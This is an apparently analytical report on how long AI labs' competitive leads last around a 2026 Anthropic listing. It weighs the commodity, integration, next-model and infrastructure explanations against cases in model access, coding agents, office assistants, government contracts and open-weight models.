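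Some doubts are about the AI boom more than about customers. In *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*, Dina (2026) reports that one strategist described Anthropic's listing as the largest in history, coming "late in the A.I. cycle". If the whole boom is near its end, Anthropic could keep its market share and still miss its growth targets.

Mowshowitz has a different reason for optimism. He thinks Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to speed up its own research, with each model helping to build a better one. Anthropic says it may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. If this gave Anthropic a growing lead, customers would stay even without contracts because no rival had anything as good. But OpenAI and Google can use their own models in the same way. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also says it will lose to its rivals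 if the plan fails, which suggests it needs faster research to keep up.

Research spending also keeps Anthropic from making very high profits. In the first half of 2026 it spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve its customers, about 15% of revenue, and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure to develop future models, about 60%. If it could safely halve the second amount, its margin would rise by 30 percentage points, and it would need much less growth to justify the offer price. A lab can do that only if customers would keep paying for a model that is no longer the best. The optimists' margins, like their retention figures, therefore depend on how much customers will still pay Anthropic once a rival has caught up.

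## Explanations of how long a lead lasts, tested on the cases

Customers who keep paying a lab after a rival has caught up must have some reason to stay. Investors and economists have four main explanations of who keeps customers, and each makes a prediction that the cases could contradict:

- Commodity. Models are interchangeable, so once rivals catch up, prices should fall to the cost of running them.
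- Integration. Leads in quality fade, but customers who have built a product into their work should stay even when a rival offers an equal one for less.
- Next model. No single lead lasts, but a lab that keeps releasing the best model should keep its customers, and lose them when its releases disappoint.
- Infrastructure. Companies that own chips, data centres and sales channels should gain share even when they launch late.

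### Interchangeable models

The commodity explanation is best known from an internal Google memo that leaked in May 2023, titled "We have no moat, and neither does OpenAI". Investors use "moat" to mean whatever protects a company from its rivals. Two months earlier, someone had posted the parameters of Meta's Llama model online. *Old Moats for New Models* (Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, 2025) describes how outsiders produced improved versions within a month. The memo's author thought these developers were doing for $100 what Google struggled to do for $10 million, and expected them to overtake the large labs.

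The memo was right that open models would spread. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that they passed half of all tokens on OpenRouter in April 2026 and have stayed above 60% since July. But they earn little. *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path* (Tech Policy Press) cites a Mozilla estimate that open models do about a third of the world's AI work for about 4% of the money.

Later critics of AI valuations predicted that the labs' prices would fall to cost, and in 2024 this seemed to be happening. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) found that 16 labs had passed OpenAI's original GPT-4 little more than a year after it had led the field alone. In blind comparisons, users would have preferred the top model to the second-ranked one only about 55% of the time. Many observers thought prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Korinek and Vipra compared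 the market to Bertrand competition, the textbook case in which sellers of identical products undercut each other until none makes a profit on an extra sale.

In the first nine months of 2026, by contrast, Anthropic had $4.8 billion in direct costs on $33.2 billion of revenue, a gross margin of about 85%. Nicolas also cites an analyst who puts the margin at about 65% after counting payments to cloud partners and the cost of serving free users. Even the lower figure is far too high for a commodity.

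Nicolas argues that the newest closed models are becoming more distinctive. On OpenRouter, closed models cost 4.3 times as much per token as open ones in January 2026 and 6.2 times as much in October. But the gap in dollars shrank from 93 cents per million tokens to 44, because the average price of closed models fell from $1.21 to $0.52 while that of open models fell from $0.28 to $0.084. The mix of models and tasks behind these averages may also have changed.

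Du found that prices halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest tier of models and every 1.55 years for the middle tier, while flagship prices showed almost no trend. The commodity explanation therefore fits older and weaker models but not the newest ones.

Competition can also take away a lab's profit even when prices stay above running costs. If a lab always has to spend its margin on the next model to keep its customers, its shareholders may do little better than the owners of a commodity business.

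### Integration into customers' work

PitchBook said that benchmark leads halve every six to 12 months, but that switching costs don't fade in the same way. It pointed out that companies had built Claude Code into their compliance procedures as well as their software systems, and that open-weight labs didn't offer the same integration and support.

Even that half-life was too long, since a Chinese model matched Claude Fable 5.1 in 52 days. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on switching costs. PitchBook's own test, net revenue retention of at least 120%, was too easy to pass in a year when AI budgets were growing so fast that Anthropic reported about 900%.

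A better test is whether customers switch when a rival offers a similar product for less, and the results are mixed. Replit moved most of its spending to OpenAI within days, even though it had built its whole product on AI models. But many engineers kept using Claude Code as its cost per user more than doubled, and large companies kept older OpenAI models in systems that worked. Integration seems to protect a supplier when a customer has many separate systems to change and spends little on each.

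*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) measures how quickly models lose usage on OpenRouter. Older versions lost share mainly because developers replaced the model inside an application, rather than because usage shifted between applications. An application can therefore remain in use long after its developer has switched model suppliers. The paper predicts that large companies with tested integrations will switch more slowly, but it has no data on them.

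### Always having the next model

A lab can keep its lead by releasing a better model before rivals match its current one. Nicolas reports that Anthropic and OpenAI release new models a median of eight weeks apart, about half the time open models take to catch up. Samsung stayed ahead in memory chips the same way. This explanation also fits Anthropic's sales, which grew faster after strong releases than after weak ones.

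But if Anthropic and OpenAI both release models this quickly, speed alone gives neither a lasting lead. Anthropic hopes to get further ahead by using AI to speed up its research, a plan Mowshowitz calls "closing the loop". If a better model makes research faster, the leader should reach the next model sooner and extend its lead.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, analysed Anthropic's internal data over about 11 weeks. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR's researchers attributed much of the speed-up to help from AI.

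OpenAI has sped up too. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) measures how well OpenAI's models, after the first stage of training, predict text from the company's own code. Since early 2026, the prediction error has fallen about seven times faster than it did from 2022 to 2025. METR measured different things at the two labs, so the results can't show which is speeding up more.

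If AI speeds up research equally for the leader and its rivals, leads get shorter. Suppose a rival needs three months to reach the leader's current level. If the rival's research doubles in speed, it needs only six weeks. The leader will have improved its models further by then, but each model will have gone unmatched for half as long. AI-assisted research makes a lead last longer only if it helps the leader more than it helps rivals.

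In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger doubts that Anthropic's acceleration is self-reinforcing. On a public index of model capability, OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same about a year later. Anthropic may just have been late to make the same training method work at scale. METR's account is harder to dismiss because METR had internal data and staff interviews, and OpenAI's progress in 2026 looks like a second acceleration. But if nostalgebraist is right, even a very well-funded rival needed about a year to get the full benefit of a known method.

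### Whether research knowledge stays inside a lab

A lead in research lasts longer if rivals can't learn how the leader achieved it. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have driven the growth in models' capabilities in recent years more than extra computing power has. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

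Training on that scale is cheap by the labs' standards. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it runs at 40% of that speed and costs $2 an hour to rent, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million. That is less than 2% of the $9.7 billion Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure for future models in the first half of 2026. Much of the rest presumably went on experiments to find out what works. A rival that already knew what works could skip many of those experiments.

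Some readers concluded that the technology would be hard to contain. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) worried that developers with far less computing power might soon be able to build dangerous models. Another commenter replied that the word "most" in "most Claude models" leaves open the possibility that the strongest, such as Fable, used more computing power.

Research on earlier models found that computing power mattered much more. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared the test scores of 809 models with their training compute, release date and developer. They estimated that ten times as much compute would raise a model's score from a third of answers correct to just over half. Compute explained 80–90% of the differences in performance at the frontier, so they doubted that any company could stay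 dominant without better access to it.

Their data end in March 2025, before the models Kaplan describes. Kaplan also says that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high, which would make the models look less efficient than they were. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because labs also need computing power to discover better algorithms. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

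Azoulay and colleagues expected patents to protect AI labs very little, so the labs would rely on secrecy and on skills that researchers learn by doing. Researchers take those skills with them when they change employer, which is one way algorithms can leak. A leaked method may help some rivals more than others. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many methods work better in larger training runs. In his hypothetical example, a method improves efficiency by 10% in a small run and fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. If a method behaved like this, a leak from Anthropic would help Google or OpenAI much more than a small startup.

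A lab may not be able to repeat its own successes. Mertens and colleagues found that two models from the same company could differ more than 40-fold in how efficiently they used compute.

The labs consider even measurements of their progress sensitive. When OpenAI published its prediction-error data, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Still, Chinese labs with far fewer resources are only about three months behind on general benchmarks. Other labs must therefore obtain much of what the leaders know, or discover it themselves, within months.

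### Chips, clouds and distribution

Pejic expects Google to do well because it owns its chips, its cloud, its models and popular products from search to smartphones. He argues that money often leads directly to better models, and Google has plenty from its other businesses. Azoulay and colleagues made this argument more generally. They expected newcomers to overcome secrecy but not established companies' control of complementary assets, including computing power, private training data and the systems that deliver models to users. Newcomers would mostly build applications on the big companies' models, as app developers do on smartphones.

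So far Azoulay and colleagues have been right about concentration but not about who would benefit. Anthropic and OpenAI, both newcomers, take 86% of American business spending on model access by Menlo's estimate, while Google's share has fallen to 9%. Azoulay and colleagues did allow that new companies might dominate. They also thought that feedback from users might entrench an early leader, but OpenAI, which had over 2 million developers using its API in November 2023, lost half its share within two years.

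The newcomers got this far by renting computing power, sometimes from competitors. PitchBook reports that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX, a competitor, $1.25 billion a month for computing power until May 2029. At that rate, SpaceX would have received about 22% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice, and PitchBook estimated that an emergency move would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. Google and Amazon are both suppliers to Anthropic and among its largest shareholders, so they profit from its success even when their own models lose customers.

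Korinek and Vipra worried that one or two companies would eventually dominate the market, because training is expensive and the largest seller can spread the cost over the most customers. Menlo's figures are consistent with that. The standard concentration index, the sum of the squares of companies' market shares, rose from about 2,800 in late 2025 to about 4,100 in 2026, though Menlo may have changed its method between the two. Du found a sharp fall in concentration over a different period, using data that relied heavily on OpenRouter.

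*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the AI supply chain, notes that higher concentration can mean that efficient companies are winning customers, so it doesn't prove that competition has weakened. The discounts of 2026 suggest that two large labs are enough for fierce competition, at least while both want to grow.

### The cases compared

| Case | Who was first | Months until a rival matched it | Share | Price | Sales | Main cause |
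|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | OpenAI, 2020 | Almost 36 | 50% of business spending in 2023, 31% in 2026 | Much lower for the same capability | At least quadrupled by 2025 | Anthropic's coding models |
| Coding editors | GitHub Copilot, on sale 2022 | 7–18 | 29% of developers in mid-2025, 21% a year later | Cursor began charging by use | Copilot unknown; Cursor over $1 billion a year | Labs' own coding agents |
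| Coding agents | Anthropic, February 2025 | 2 for a similar product, about 12 for a popular one | About 63% of revenue from Claude Code and Codex, August 2026 | 40% less per task with Opus 5.5 | $2.5 billion a year in February 2026, about $15 billion in August | OpenAI's better models, app and free usage |
| Office assistants | OpenAI, August 2023 | 2 | 7 million seats in 2025; Microsoft 30 million in 2026 | Microsoft often 20–40% below list | Seats rising at both | Microsoft's existing contracts |
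| Office agents | Anthropic, January 2026 | 3–6 | Unknown | Included in existing plans | Unknown | OpenAI's and Microsoft's existing users |
| Replit and Rippling | Anthropic, as main supplier | Rival already available | 57% of Rippling's coding work in May 2026, 18% in October | Over 30% off for Replit | Anthropic's total still rising | Price |
| Classified networks | Anthropic, March 2025 | About 14, to rivals' agreements | Due to reach zero by October 2026 | Not a factor | Award worth up to $200 million | Dispute over terms of use |
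| Licences for US agencies | OpenAI, August 2025 | Less than 1 | Unknown | $1, then half off tokens | Almost nothing in the first year | Similar offers from rivals |
| Open-weight models | Closed American models | 2–3 | Closed models had 94% of business spending in 2025, 96% in 2026 | 80% less for a match to Fable 5.1 | Closed-model tokens up 12-fold | Buyers pay for reliability |

Many of these figures come from sellers or their investors. Menlo estimated the shares of spending on model access and open-weight models, JetBrains surveyed developers about Copilot, and TickerTrends estimated Claude Code's revenue after February.

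A long head start didn't guarantee a lasting lead. OpenAI had a head start of almost three years in model access but lost half its share. Anthropic's coding agent came out two months before a similar one, and Anthropic still leads.

### Which explanation fits which customers

Wholesale buyers come closest to treating the labs as interchangeable. Replit switched labs for a discount, and Spellbook switched when its supplier began competing with it. But both chose another leading lab rather than the cheapest model available, so they treated the best models as substitutes only for each other. Cursor's decision to train its own model on an open-weight base fits the commodity explanation better. Rippling shows that an ordinary business can act like a wholesale buyer when it wants to cut costs and its engineers can easily change tools.

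The next-model explanation best fits most business spending on model access and coding. Anthropic passed OpenAI in model access with better coding models, and Codex started growing quickly only after OpenAI's models improved. Integration helps explain why large companies moved later and why Claude Code kept its users, but it didn't stop new work from going to rivals. Copilot is the clearest evidence against the infrastructure explanation in coding, because it lost users despite Microsoft's distribution.

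Infrastructure matters much more in office work, where Microsoft sold far more seats than OpenAI despite starting later. But most workers who had a choice preferred ChatGPT, so Microsoft's advantage is stronger with the employers who buy assistants than with the workers who use them. Cowork's rivals also relied on their existing users, but without comparable sales figures, it is too early to say whether Anthropic's early start helped.

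These explanations fit government buyers less well. Claude was slow to remove from classified systems because it was integrated into them, but Anthropic still lost its position after the defence secretary ordered the removal. Amazon and Palantir kept their places on those networks, as the infrastructure explanation predicts. The labs offered near-free licences to win future customers, not because their products had become commodities, and OpenAI and Anthropic raised their prices when the offers ended.

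Open-weight models are the hardest case for the commodity explanation, because they are cheap and nearly as capable as closed models, yet customers still spend nearly all their money on closed ones. They also limit how well integration can protect a lead, because a customer can keep its application and send the easier work to a cheaper model.

Anthropic's market valuation doesn't yet show which explanation is right, because it depends on years of growth that integration, better models or a larger market could each provide. The explanations will be easier to separate when customers' AI budgets stop growing. If integration keeps customers, Anthropic should then retain its existing work even after releasing several weaker models in a row. Customers who stay for the best model should instead start moving that work elsewhere within months.
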